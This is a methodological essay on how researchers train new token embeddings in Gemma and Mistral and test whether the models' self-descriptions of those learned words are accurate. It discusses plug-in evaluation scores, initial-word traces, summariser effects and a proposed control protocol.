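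The instruction questions also went badly here. Four of the six replies recommend taking a deep breath, and one for ~short also recommends positive affirmations and visualising success. Since this advice appears for two words with very different meanings, it probably comes from how Mistral responds to a request to be introspective, not from either word. A baseline transcript without the learned words would have shown this directly, but Park and colleagues don't mention collecting one.

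Park and colleagues looked more closely at the invented words that Mistral sometimes used when describing ~kidmode. Each was a string of several existing tokens, so Mistral had built it from ordinary pieces of words and had not simply output the learned token. They suggest that *poornessily* may combine "poor", in the sense of unadorned, with an adverb ending, which would make it a short description of ~kidmode. They also guess that Mistral was trying to write ~kidmode itself, in which case *poornessily* would be a failed attempt to write the word. One way to test this second guess would be to train the model as Africa and Holmes do, with the new word in some of the answers. If the guess is right, the invented words should become rarer.

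Park and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 condense Mistral's answers into one instruction per word. The instruction for ~kidmode is to give simple, child-friendly explanations with playful examples and no jargon, and the one for ~short is to use as few words as possible. Both are easy to follow and match what the researchers intended. Park and colleagues prepared them to substitute for the learned words and measure the effect, but they report no score for either instruction, so it is unknown whether Mistral's own descriptions would make it behave as the learned words do.

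## Testing a description by putting it in place of the word

Hewitt and colleagues scored the instructions that Gemini had written from Gemma's answers. In their test, called plug-in evaluation, they replaced a learned word in a prompt with its description and measured whether the description changed Gemma's answers in the same way as the word.

A one-word description can directly replace the learned word, so "Give me a ~long answer" becomes "Give me a detailed answer". Gemini's instructions are a paragraph long, so they presumably replace the whole request. Either way, Gemma reads only ordinary English, without the learned word. If its answers still become shorter or more flattering, the description must be responsible.

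### From raw scores to the gap closed

The researchers score the new answers on the same measure that they used for the word, then convert the average into the gap closed:

gap closed = (x − default) / (training examples − default)

Here x is the average for Gemma's answers with the description in the prompt. The other two numbers are the averages for its ordinary answers and for the examples that taught it the word. A description closes 0 percent of the gap if it leaves Gemma's ordinary average unchanged, and 100 percent if it moves that average to match the examples. The result is negative if the average moves away from that of the examples, and above 100 percent if it moves past it.

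For ~short, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787.1 words and the training examples averaged 90.1, a gap of 697.0 words. With the description in the prompt, Gemma's answers averaged 22.6 words. This is 764.5 words shorter than its ordinary answers, or 110 percent of the gap.

The word *like* makes up 0.3 percent of Gemma's ordinary answers and 9.0 percent of the training examples for ~like. The description raised the share in Gemma's answers to 3.1 percent, which closed 32 percent of the gap between the two. An answer in which about one word in 32 is *like* would still sound odd to most people, so the low score means only that the training examples were much odder.

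The formula puts very different measures on one scale, so the amount a percentage point stands for depends on the measure. Ten points are about 70 words for ~short and about 0.6 of a rating point for ~wrong.

### Scores for the seven descriptions

The last column of this table is the change the description makes divided by the change the word makes. Hewitt and colleagues don't report this ratio.

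| Word | Result with the word | Result with the description | Gap closed by the word | Gap closed by the description | Description's effect as a share of the word's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~long | 1,046 words | 1,061 words | 36% | 39% | 105% |
| ~short | 54 words | 22.6 words | 105% | 110% | 104% |
| ~single-sentence | 1.9 sentences | 2.1 sentences | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| ~like | 9.3% *like* | 3.1% *like* | 103% | 32% | 31% |
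| ~flattery | rating 8.7 | rating 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 97% |
| ~refusal | rating 8.7 | rating 7.2 | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| ~wrong | rating 7.8 | rating 9.3 | 103% | 127% | 123% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | |

Four of the descriptions did at least as well as the words they describe, and the one for ~flattery came very close. Single-word descriptions did far worse. The first synonym for each word closed 25 percent of the gap on average.

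The description of ~long scores only 39 percent, but this somewhat understates how accurately it describes the word. The formula compares the description with the training examples, but the description only needs to predict the effect of using ~long. The word itself fell far short of its training examples, and the description falls short by almost the same amount.

That match could be a coincidence, because the instruction calls for a level of detail that "borders on overwhelming", and 1,061 words is hardly overwhelming from a model that normally writes 778. Perhaps Gemma just has trouble writing much longer answers, and any strongly worded request for length would produce about the same number of words. The training examples came from a stronger model that was told to "Be as verbose as possible". Giving Gemma the same instruction would show how long its answers can get, but Hewitt and colleagues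 report no such score for any of the seven words.

The other low scores, for ~like and ~refusal, stay low in the last column, so these descriptions do leave out much of each word's effect.

The averages of 83 and 92 percent are inflated because scores above 100 percent offset scores below it. The extra 27 points for ~wrong and 10 for ~short offset more than half of the 68 points that the ~like description lacks, even though a description that makes Gemma's answers too short does nothing to explain ~like. Capping every score at 100 percent lowers the averages to about 78 percent for the descriptions and 90 percent for the words, and widens the gap between them from 9 points to 12.

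One could go further and count an overshoot as an error, so that 127 percent becomes 73. The averages would then be about 73 and 88 percent. One argument for this is that someone who judged ~short by its description would expect answers less than half as long as the ones it produces.

The preprint gives no error bars, so it's also hard to know whether small differences are meaningful. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 100 answers would be uncertain by about 0.2 points, or roughly 3 percentage points of gap closed. The 100 and 103 percent for ~flattery would then be a tie, while the 127 percent for ~wrong would be well outside the noise.

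A larger source of uncertainty is that each score depends on one trained word and one instruction. Gemini might write a rather different instruction on a second attempt, and nobody has reported how much the score would change. The version Hewitt and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, appears to report the same scores, still mainly from one small Gemma model. It adds GPT-5, but only in a test of the single word *lack*.

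### What the swap establishes

Without this test, people would have to judge descriptions by how plausible they sound, and they would accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. The instruction for ~like mentions using *like* often, so a reader who knew the concept might accept it, but putting it in place of the word produces less than a third of the habit. The instruction for ~wrong reads like nonsense, and most readers would reject it, yet it has a huge effect on Gemma's answers. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers nearly rejected a good description themselves, taking the synonym *lack* for a negative result until they tried it in a prompt.

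Earlier work had already given reasons to distrust plausible readings of trained vectors. One older method reads a vector as the ordinary word whose embedding is nearest to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any task and any piece of text, even text that is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it, there is a sequence of trained vectors that reads as that text and still performs the task nearly as well as the best possible sequence. If that is right, nobody can tell what the vectors do by reading them, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

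Replacing the word with its description is a causal test because the description is the only thing added to an ordinary question. If the score changes, the description is sufficient to change it. The score can't show whether the description and the learned word produce the same kind of answer, because a single number leaves out almost everything about an answer.

### How a poor description can score 127 percent

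The stronger model that wrote the training examples for ~wrong had been told to give a "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect answer". The description of ~wrong is an instruction to fail in a very different way, by replying with random words or characters and avoiding complete sentences.

If someone asks for the capital of Australia, an answer in the style of the training examples might name Sydney and add a confident paragraph about how it became the capital. An answer that follows the description might be "bicycle". A judge who rates only how wrong an answer is has no reason to treat these differently, and might well find "bicycle" more wrong. That may be why the description received a rating of 9.3, while the training examples, which a capable model had written specifically to be wrong, received 7.6.

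The description predicts the score better than it predicts the behaviour. A reader who trusted it because of the 127 percent would expect ~wrong to produce broken sentences and stray words, not fluent falsehoods.

This criticism assumes that ~wrong produces fluent falsehoods. The rating can't confirm that, because it would also be high if ~wrong produced gibberish. Training did make fluent wrong answers more probable, and Gemma gave one when it planned to measure the water in a glass with a really big spoon. If ~wrong produced gibberish on ordinary questions, the description would be accurate and the problem would be in the training. Reading a few dozen answers would show which it produces.

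Several of the other descriptions also contain claims that their scores don't test:

- For ~flattery, Gemma is supposed to describe its own responses with at least three superlatives, such as "brilliant", and to emphasise its capacity for deep understanding. The judge rates flattery of the user, so the score of 100 percent is no evidence that ~flattery makes Gemma praise itself.
- For ~single-sentence, the answer may be an exact quotation or a "pre-defined example". A sentence count can't show whether answers to real questions look like this. It misses tone as well. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that Gemma's answers are less terse after a plain request for a single sentence than after the learned word.
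- For ~refusal, the instruction applies only "when the user's input contains the 'neologism' placeholder". After the swap there is no placeholder, apart from the mention of one in the instruction itself, so Gemma could reasonably have ignored the whole paragraph. It earned a refusal rating of 7.2 anyway. Perhaps it read the instruction loosely and declined to answer, or perhaps the judge counted vague and truncated replies as refusals.

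A bad description can still score well. Suppose a model described ~short, ~single-sentence, ~refusal and ~wrong all as "answer every question with the single word *no*". This would be a bad description of all four words. But if Gemma followed it, it would close 113 percent of the gap for ~short and 100 percent for ~single-sentence, more than the real descriptions of those words. It would probably do well for ~refusal and ~wrong too.

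### Measuring more than one trait

One remedy is to score each word and its description on all seven measures instead of only the word's own. A good description would have to match its word on all seven. The invented *no* description would fail for ~wrong on word count alone, provided that real ~wrong answers are a paragraph long. So would the actual description, if Gemma followed it and replied with single random words. Hewitt and colleagues already have the judges and counters needed for this, but they report only one measure for each description.

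The researchers did use a broader test on the five AxBench words, but they applied it to the learned words and not to descriptions. It gives separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays close to the lowest rating. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero overall. Replying "bicycle" to a question about Australia would probably earn a zero for following the instruction, however wrong it was.

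Park and colleagues had a similar worry about their words for Mistral, since a model can score well for shortness by giving answers too short to be useful. They had a second judge rate every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and relevance. The median rating was 9 for all the methods they compared, so the learned words' scores did not come from uselessly short answers. They did not test descriptions either. For ~wrong, a combined rating would be hard to interpret, because the answers are supposed to be inaccurate. A rating for relevance alone would separate a relevant wrong answer, such as "Sydney", from an irrelevant one, such as "bicycle".

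Their results also show that an average can mislead. For comparison with the learned word, they fine-tuned Mistral to give short answers. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 346.3 words, compared with 303.1 for the original model, so the gap closed was −16.5 percent. The average was high because some answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The median answer had 75.5 words, which gives a gap closed of 86.9 percent. A description such as the one for ~wrong, which calls for either excited confusion or an unhelpfully brief reply, could easily produce a mixture of answers that no average would describe.

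### Asking a judge to tell the answers apart

All of these measures require someone to choose the right trait in advance. A more open test would give a judge two answers to the same question, one written with the learned word in the prompt and the other with the description in its place. After seeing some labelled pairs, the judge would say which answer came from which prompt. If it was right only half the time, the description would have reproduced everything the judge could detect. This test could catch differences nobody had planned to measure, such as the terse tone of ~single-sentence.

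On its own, the test would be too harsh, because a word may have picked up some of the stronger model's phrasing from its training examples, and a sensible description might not mention it. A fair version would also measure how easily the judge can tell answers produced with the word from those Gemma gives under the original English instruction. A description that did as well as the original instruction would be about as good as one could hope for. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report a test of this kind.

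### Checking the training answers themselves

One can also test a description without generating new answers, by putting it in the prompt and calculating the probability that the model assigns to the answers used to train the word. The description of ~wrong would probably do badly on this test, despite its 127 percent, because an instruction to reply with random words should make Gemma assign a lower probability to a fluent paragraph of false Australian history.

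Hewitt and colleagues don't report this test for their words, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, ran it on soft prompts, which are sequences of trained vectors that take the place of ordinary prompt text. They told a model to love an animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors on those numbers, which contained no mention of the animal, and asked the same model several times to describe the soft prompt. They kept the description that made the numbers most probable.

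For each piece of text, they measured the loss on 500 held-back lists, where a lower loss means the lists are more probable. They also measured how often the model named the animal as its favourite with the text in its prompt, and whether the text mentioned the animal. For comparison, they ran several automatic searches for text that would lower the loss, including some that ignored readability. The last row shows the search that reached the lowest loss.

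| Text in the prompt | Loss | Model names the animal as its favourite | Text mentions the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | |
| Model's own description | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 runs |
| Unreadable text from a search | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 runs |

Applying the gap-closed formula to the loss gives 76 percent for the model's own description and 63 percent for the unreadable text. The two are fairly close on probability alone, but the unreadable text hardly affects the model's favourite animal, so it fails the behavioural test. For ~wrong, a bad description passes the behavioural test but would probably fail the probability test. Researchers can run both tests, as Hu and colleagues did.

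In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues tested whether a reader could use a description. A language model acting as an auditor read the recovered text and made five guesses about how the trained model's behaviour might have changed, and a separate judge checked whether any guess was right. One text came from data that the researchers had selected to make a model agree with its users. It contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being very judgmental about carbs, and it got a perfect score. Because only one of the five guesses had to be right, invented details did not lower the score, so this test can reject gibberish but is poor at catching a description that says too much.

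### Trying different questions

Different descriptions can easily earn the same score on open-ended questions like those in LIMA. Questions on which the competing descriptions predict different answers would be more informative.

A multiple-choice quiz would be enough to test a description of ~wrong. Suppose each question has four options and Gemma normally gets most questions right. If ~wrong makes Gemma avoid the truth, its score should fall towards zero, well below the 25 percent it would get by guessing. If ~wrong only makes Gemma careless or confused, its score should stay at 25 percent or above. If the published description is accurate, many of Gemma's replies won't be among the options.

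Hewitt and colleagues tested some of their words in new phrasings, such as "Answer in a ~wrong manner", which changes the request but not the kind of question. They report no such tests for the descriptions.

### Running the procedure without the word

A description may also improve a score for reasons unrelated to the trained vector. To check this, one can ask the same questions without the learned word, condense the answers in the same way, and score the resulting instruction. Hewitt and colleagues collected such answers, but they gave them to Gemini as a baseline and didn't score an instruction made from them alone.

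*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes this control for a model that finds objects in images. The researchers trained one to three new tokens for each of twenty sets of images, on ten annotated images per set. They then put the trained tokens in the model's prompt and asked it to describe the objects, condensed the descriptions into one instruction, and tested that instruction without the tokens.

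The model's detection accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 10.8 when the prompt gave only the names of the objects and 12.5 with the instruction made using the trained tokens. An instruction made in the same way without those tokens scored 12.2, so most of the improvement came from having the model describe the images and summarise its descriptions. The trained tokens added an average of 0.3 points, but their effect varied widely. They improved the instruction for ten of the sets, by 1.9 points on average, and made it worse for the other ten, by 1.4. These are single runs, and the researchers treat differences of less than about a point on any one set as ties.

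*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related problem with methods that use one model to describe another's internal activity. On some common tests, the describing model could do well using only the text the other model had read, so a good score didn't show that it had learned anything from the internal activity.

The control probably matters less for Hewitt and colleagues' seven words than it did for the images. Almost any careful description of an object might help a model find it, but ordinary answers from Gemma are unlikely to yield an instruction that makes it flatter people or get things wrong. For ~wrong, a row of random numbers would be a stricter comparison. If Gemma could not interpret a word, it might well describe the word's responses as incomplete, incoherent and full of random characters, and an instruction based on that description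 could also get a high rating for wrongness.

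## Finding out where a description comes from

A description can be accurate, or score well when it replaces the word, even if Gemma never worked out what the word means. Some of the description may be left over from the initial word. Some may come from a person or a summariser who noticed how Gemma behaved while answering. Some may be what a chatbot writes whenever anyone asks about its behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues published transcripts that contain signs of all three, but they didn't design their experiments to distinguish between these sources.

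### The word that training started from

If e₀ is the initial word's row and Δ is the total change that training makes to it, the finished row is

e = e₀ + Δ

The loss depends only on how Gemma responds to requests like "Give me a ~like answer". It doesn't reward moving away from *single*, so any part of e₀ that has no effect on those responses can stay unchanged. That part may still strongly affect Gemma's answer when someone asks for synonyms.

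This table puts the initial words next to the synonyms that Gemma gave.

| Learned word | Initial word | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| ~like | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single, alone |
| ~flattery | single | unmatched, unrivalled, uncommon, unique, distinct, individual, unparalleled, unusual, unconventional, uncomplicated |
| ~refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional, deficient, element, component, part, unit, segment |
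| ~wrong | single | small, tiny, little, mini, micro |
| ~short | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical, corresponding |
| ~single-sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text, citation, verbatim, assertion |
| ~long | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific, voluminous, comprehensive, laborious, prolonged |

Each of the lists for ~like and ~short could have come from a thesaurus entry for its initial word, and each includes that word. Someone who saw only these two lists would probably immediately guess the initial words, *single* and *accurate*, but would have no idea that ~like was about saying *like* and ~short was about brevity.

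Some of the other lists look like mixtures. Half of the ~refusal list describes something that doesn't work, which suits a refusal, and the other half is words for one piece of a larger thing. In the ~flattery list, *unique* and *individual* are close to *single*, while *unmatched* and *unrivalled* are used to praise someone for being the only one of their kind. The ~wrong list doesn't fit either wrongness or *single* very well.

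None of the words for ~single-sentence means *accurate*, but *citation* and *verbatim* come close. Gemma's longer descriptions of ~single-sentence also oddly required the sentence to be an exact quotation. If the row still carried some of *accurate*, an "accurate sentence" might well be one that repeats a source word for word.

The clear exception is ~long, since every word on its list suits a long answer and only *detailed* is at all close to *accurate*. This is surprising because ~long changed Gemma's behaviour the least of the seven, closing 36 percent of the gap, while ~like closed 103 percent and still produced only synonyms for *single*, the word it started from. So weak training can't fully explain these traces.

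The initial word, *single*, may also have contributed to the description of ~wrong that scored 127 percent. Gemma's reply about bananas and Gemini's final instruction both call for a "single, randomly selected word". The training examples were about being incorrect, not about giving one-word answers, so *single* is a plausible source of that phrase. If so, the highest-scoring description in the experiment worked partly because of a word that the researchers chose for being unrelated to correctness.

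This is only a reading of the published lists, and a reader who looks for connections between words can easily find them. A fairer check would be to show judges the seven lists without the learned words and ask which came from *single* and which from *accurate*.

A better control is to ask Gemma the same twelve questions before training. At that point the rows for ~like, ~flattery, ~refusal and ~wrong are identical, so one set of answers about *single* would serve as a baseline for all four, and one set about *accurate* would serve for the other three, making 24 answers in total. It would also help to score the instructions made from these answers, because the initial words aren't entirely neutral. Asking for an "accurate" answer cut Gemma's average answer from 787 words to 597, so a description of ~short that came entirely from *accurate* could still partly pass the plug-in evaluation.

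The other control is to train the same concept from several different initial words. Park and colleagues provide a rough comparison, since they started their ~short from *general*. Mistral's synonyms for it show no trace of *exact* or *precise*, and the stray remarks about "Average" and, in one reply, "Middling" are probably traces of *general*. This would be expected if the initial word matters, but the difference could also arise because Mistral is a larger model and was trained on different examples. Their ~kidmode also started from *general*, yet its synonyms show no trace of that word.

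*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained new tokens to help a model find objects in images, starting each token from the row for a blank space. When simply asked to describe the trained tokens, the model usually treated them as blank spaces. The paper chose the space because it leaves the meaning of a prompt unchanged, and this starting point led to better detection on average than the others tried. A blank space might also suit a learned word that someone plans to ask about, because nobody would mistake a trace of the space for part of the word's meaning.

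### Behaviour on display

Gemma's synonyms for ~flattery make more sense in the original transcripts than in the table. Gemma followed *Unmatched* with "You're simply the best, and there's no comparison!" and added similar praise after the other words. A reader can tell from the style of these answers that ~flattery has something to do with compliments, but could not tell much from words like *uncommon* and *uncomplicated* alone.

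Mistral did something similar with ~kidmode. When Park and colleagues asked about its tone, the answer began with a promise to be friendly and encouraging, which could describe almost any chatbot. But the rest of the answer sounds like someone talking to a seven-year-old, as it lists Mistral's favourite colour, food and animal and calls pizza "just the best".

A model can also base a description on the style of its own answer, because it computes each new token from everything it has written so far. In one answer about ~flattery, Gemma first called the user "my dear" and said its tone was almost as impressive as they were, then promised "playful admiration". It could have based that description on the compliment it had just written rather than getting it directly from the learned word.

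To rule this out, a researcher can measure the probability Gemma assigns to each of several descriptions before it writes anything. The prompt would offer lettered options, such as praising the user, refusing to help and answering briefly, and the researcher would compare the probabilities of the letters with ~flattery in the prompt and with *single* in its place. Because the answer is only one letter, it can't include compliments. The researcher should change the order of the options between trials, in case Gemma tends to pick A regardless of what it stands for. The results would be harder to interpret for ~wrong, because if that word works, it might make Gemma avoid the correct option.

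One can also remove the trained request, "Give me a ~flattery answer", so that the prompt mentions the word without asking Gemma to act on it. The early experiment with ~single-sentence asked its question this way and got a list of negations. Without the request, Gemma is less likely to display the behavior, but the word may not mean much to it outside its usual context.

In a small experiment reported in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, researchers trained ten vectors to make a language model add or multiply a list of numbers that came with no instructions. When they asked about the vectors alone, the model wrote fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When they put numbers after the vectors, as in training, the model could often name the operation, for example by rewording the prompt as "Multiply 53 by 93." So a model's failure to explain a word outside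 its usual context is weak evidence that it has learned nothing it can explain.

Success in the usual context is ambiguous too, since a model about to multiply two numbers may mention multiplication simply because it has started the task. But a model can also do a task correctly and still misdescribe it. With the vectors for adding one-digit numbers, the model gave the right answer 96 percent of the time, yet it misdescribed these vectors more often than any others, as an instruction to continue a sequence.

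### What the summariser adds

The summariser can detect a habit in Gemma's answers even if Gemma never describes it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with ~like, and the wording of Gemini's instruction supports them. The instruction is to qualify statements with "like, a little bit". Gemma never described doing this, but it used that exact phrase four times in one answer about its tone.

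Other instructions contain directions for answering the questionnaire. The ~refusal instruction includes a direction to list words such as "ineffective" and then add a stray symbol if the prompt asks for synonyms. The ~short instruction covers what to emphasise when someone asks the model to describe itself. These directions are strange in an account of refusing or being brief, but they make more sense if Gemini was trying to write instructions that would reproduce the transcripts. Such instructions would naturally copy the transcripts' style as well as their claims.

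A summariser can also improve a description by leaving things out. Most of Mistral's answers to the instruction questions included advice to take a deep breath, but neither of the instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for Park and colleagues mentions breathing. Claude presumably left the advice out because it had nothing to do with short or child-friendly answers. This was sensible, but it means Claude was using its own idea of what the word was likely to mean, so a capable summariser might produce a tidy instruction from answers that were mostly noise.

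Two extra instructions would show how much this happens. For the first, another model would keep only the statements in Gemma's answers about the word or about how Gemma will respond, and rewrite them in plain prose without examples. Gemini would then work from those statements alone. For ~like, it would read about isolated thoughts, small parts and puppyish enthusiasm, but it couldn't tell that Gemma kept saying *like*.

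For the second, Gemini would read twelve answers that Gemma had written to ordinary questions, such as how to make tiramisu, with the learned word in the prompt. It would see no answers about the word itself. If the resulting instruction worked as well as the published one, asking Gemma what the word meant would have added nothing measurable. The method would still be useful, but it would amount to a strong model studying a weaker one's output, which requires no self-description.

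This second instruction might even be better for ~wrong than the published one. If ~wrong produces fluent falsehoods, a summariser reading a dozen of them would surely mention that they are false. The published instruction doesn't mention this.

### Talk that the question invites

The wording of a question can end up in the description. In the instruction questions, the researchers ask Gemma to be "honest and introspective", and Gemma's answers about ~like include a request to respond as a "very, very honest and introspective language model". In its answers about ~flattery, the imagined assistant is a "master of introspection". Gemini then called for an introspective tone in its instruction for ~like and for emphasis on introspection in its instruction for ~flattery. Neither word had anything to do with introspection, so Gemma seems to have repeated the researchers' wording, and Gemini seems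 to have taken it as part of each word's meaning.

The ~like instruction opens by asking for a tone that is "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward". On this reading, *solitary* comes from the initial word, *introspective* comes from the question, and the useful part, about saying *like*, comes from Gemini seeing Gemma's outputs. That leaves almost nothing that Gemma could have learned from the training examples and then reported.

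The baseline transcript should have helped Gemini ignore anything the questions themselves elicited, but its summary still included *introspective*. Giving a summariser a baseline is evidently not enough to ensure that it leaves out the effects of the questions.

The prefill for questions about tone has a similar effect, because almost any chatbot can complete "I'll use a very ~short tone that" with something pleasant. Mistral twice completed it with something about being curious about the user's perspective, and for ~kidmode it wrote "friendly and curious". As with the advice to take a deep breath, the overlap between the answers for two such different words suggests that these remarks come from the question.

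A more direct control is to shuffle the 2,560 numbers in the trained row, which keeps the vector's length the same but should destroy whatever meaning it gained in training. Gemma's answers would then show what the prefill can elicit when there is no learned meaning to report.

### A control that removes only the trained vectors

The image experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* is the best example to follow for these controls because it compares two complete runs of the same procedure. Both runs used the same frozen model, training images, question, summarising step and method of scoring the final instruction. The only difference was whether the prompt contained the trained tokens when the model described the objects.

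The tokens accounted for only 0.3 points of a 1.7-point improvement. The results varied so much across the twenty sets of images that the average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, so the true contribution could easily be zero.

Without this comparison, it would have seemed clear that the model had put what the tokens encoded into words. The model mentioned finer details of the objects when the tokens were in the prompt, and the final instruction matched the best automatic prompt search that the researchers tested. The tokens certainly encoded something useful, because the model scored 14.7 when it used them directly and 12.5 when it used the instruction.

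The averages may hide a real effect in some areas. The tokens improved the instruction by 4.1 points for aerial images and by 2.6 for documents, where the model was already weak. But each of these categories has only two sets of images, and the scores depend heavily on chance during training. When the researchers repeated the training for images of lacrosse, the same method scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2.

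This control needs one change for a learned word. The researchers could leave the trained tokens out of the prompt because they sat between the image and the text, but leaving out a learned word produces "Give me a answer", which is not a normal request. Putting the untrained initial word in its place avoids this problem and also measures what that word contributes. The comparison would still not separate a description from a display, because removing the trained vector removes both. Separating them requires the single letters and the rewritten answers.

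### A protocol for ~like

~like is a good word to test because its effect is easy to count and its published description seems to draw on every source discussed here.

1. Before training, ask all twelve questions about *single*, and have Gemini turn the answers into an instruction.
2. Train ~like from four unrelated initial words, such as *single*, *accurate*, *general* and *green*. Train three copies from each, with the examples in a different order, and keep only those that close most of the gap.
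3. Ask about every copy, and also about a shuffled version of its row.
4. Offer lettered descriptions and record the probability of each letter before Gemma writes anything. The correct option should say "overuses a filler word" and not contain *like*, because ~like makes *like* more probable whether or not Gemma understands the word.
5. For each copy, have Gemini write three instructions: one from the full answers, one from the rewritten statements and one from ordinary answers. Don't tell it which copy it is working on, and don't give it a baseline.
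6. Put each instruction in place of the word, and count how often Gemma says *like* on the same 100 test questions.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for the untrained word match those for ~like, and the synonyms change when the initial word changes | The initial word supplied the description |
| The correct letter is no more probable with ~like than with the untrained word, but Gemma says *like* throughout its written answers | The information is in the display |
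| The instruction from full answers works, and the one from rewritten statements doesn't | The summariser inferred the habit from Gemma's style |
| The instruction from ordinary answers works as well as the one from full answers | Asking about the word added little |
| The same remarks appear for the shuffled row | The question or the prefill invited them |
| The correct letter becomes more probable from every initial word, and the rewritten statements mention the habit and work as an instruction | Gemma can report what it learned |

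The published transcripts suggest that the last result is unlikely for ~like. None of Gemma's twelve answers mentions the habit, so an instruction made from rewritten statements would probably leave the share of *like* close to its ordinary 0.3 percent. The synonyms would probably follow the initial word, at least for *single*. The results for the lettered options are harder to predict, because Gemma may recognise a description that it would never write on its own.

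None of this would take much computing time. Park and colleagues trained their ~short in about four hours on one rented graphics processor, using a model nearly twice the size of Gemma. Training twelve copies of ~like should therefore take about two days. If there were time for a second word, ~long would be a good choice, because its synonyms already look independent of the word it started from.

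## Synonyms that work on models but not on people

Gemma described an early version of the learned word ~single-sentence with one word, *lack*. A lack of something has no obvious connection with answering in one sentence, but when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers became much shorter. They call *lack* a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to the learned word but that makes a model behave as the learned word does.

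If such words are common, a model's correct answer about what it has learned could look like nonsense to the person who asked. So far the evidence is one striking case and a table of weaker ones.

### Where *lack* came from

The researchers trained this early word with the simple likelihood loss, starting from a word they considered almost meaningless. They prompted Gemma only for ten synonyms, with no framing sentence and no prefill. Gemma's output began with the claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", followed by the synonyms *no*, *lack*, *absence*, *negation*, *denial*, *un-*, *without*, *not*, *zero* and *void*.

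The etymology is false. The usual Ancient Greek words for "not" are *ou* and *mē*, and the researchers had only just created the new word. But the ten synonyms are reasonable ones for "not", so Gemma could have produced them all from the etymology once it had written it. Only the general idea of "not" or "without" had to come from the trained vector.

Even that is slightly uncertain. In the printed reply, Gemma writes the learned word itself, which it normally can't do. Perhaps the researchers hadn't yet blocked the word in this early experiment. The list would also make sense if Gemma had somehow read the word's name instead of its vector, since logicians use a tilde to mean "not". But then Gemma would probably have mentioned sentences.

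When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to each question, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 percent of the gap to the training examples. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the learned word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a nearly usable recipe in four short sentences.

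Gemma's whole reply about tiramisu has eleven words but six full stops, so counting sentences may understate how much *lack* shortens an answer, and it also misses the clipped style. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* treats this style as evidence that *lack* describes the learned word better than the English phrase "single-sentence" does, since "single-sentence" produces less terse answers. That may be right, but the only example given is the tiramisu recipe, and nobody has measured terseness over the full set of questions.

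### Fifty words in the same sentence

For the seven words in their main experiment, Hewitt and colleagues collected fifty synonyms from Gemma and tried each in the sentence "Give me a … answer". This table shows the first synonym they list for each word and the one that worked best.

| Learned word | First synonym | Gap closed | Best synonym | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~long | detailed | −1% | voluminous | 24% |
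| ~short | exact | 36% | identical | 58% |
| ~single-sentence | statement | 86% | statement | 86% |
| ~like | solitary | 2% | single | 5% |
| ~flattery | unmatched | 17% | unparalleled | 33% |
| ~refusal | ineffective | 23% | nonfunctional | 44% |
| ~wrong | small | 13% | tiny | 24% |
| Average | | 25% | | 39% |

The averages depend heavily on *statement*. Without ~single-sentence, they drop to 15 percent for the first synonym and 31 percent for the best. The figures for the best synonyms are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each synonym using the same scores they report for it.

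*Lack* isn't among the fifty. For the later version of ~single-sentence, which the researchers trained differently and asked about with a different prompt, the model gave seven other words. *Statement* scored highest, at 86 percent, followed by *assertion* at 71, *text* at 60, *declaration* at 51, *verbatim* at 33, *citation* at 14 and *record* at 0. Most of this order would not surprise an English speaker, since people usually make a statement or an assertion in a sentence, whereas a record can be any length. *Statement* also reduced the number of sentences more than *lack* did, to 7.0 from the same starting point.

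Ordinary English usage also explains much of the ~flattery list. People use *unrivaled* almost entirely as praise, so it isn't very surprising that asking for an unrivaled answer produces some praise. The researchers present the word as a machine-only synonym because it closed 25 percent of the gap, but the answers averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for flattery, compared with 8.5 for the training examples. *Unparalleled*, which is also praise, had the largest effect of the ten words, while *distinct* and *individual* closed about 4 percent of the gap and *uncomplicated* had no effect.

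The ~refusal list is the clearest case. Its words for things that don't work properly closed between 15 and 44 percent of the gap, while its words for parts of something, such as *element* and *unit*, closed between 1 and 9 percent. The researchers call the most effective of the ten words, *nonfunctional*, intuitive. They write that it causes incorrect answers and closes 45.9 percent of the gap, but their table lists it under refusals, at 44 percent. The text probably contains an error, because the preprint gives no wrongness rating for *nonfunctional*.

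That leaves the ~wrong list as the best source of candidates. Few people would connect *small*, *tiny*, *little*, *mini* and *micro* with error, yet they raised the wrongness rating of Gemma's answers from 1.3 to between 2.2 and 2.8. A simple explanation would be that asking for a tiny answer produces a very short one, which the judge rates as more wrong because of what it leaves out. Rating the answers to "Give me a short answer" for wrongness would test this.

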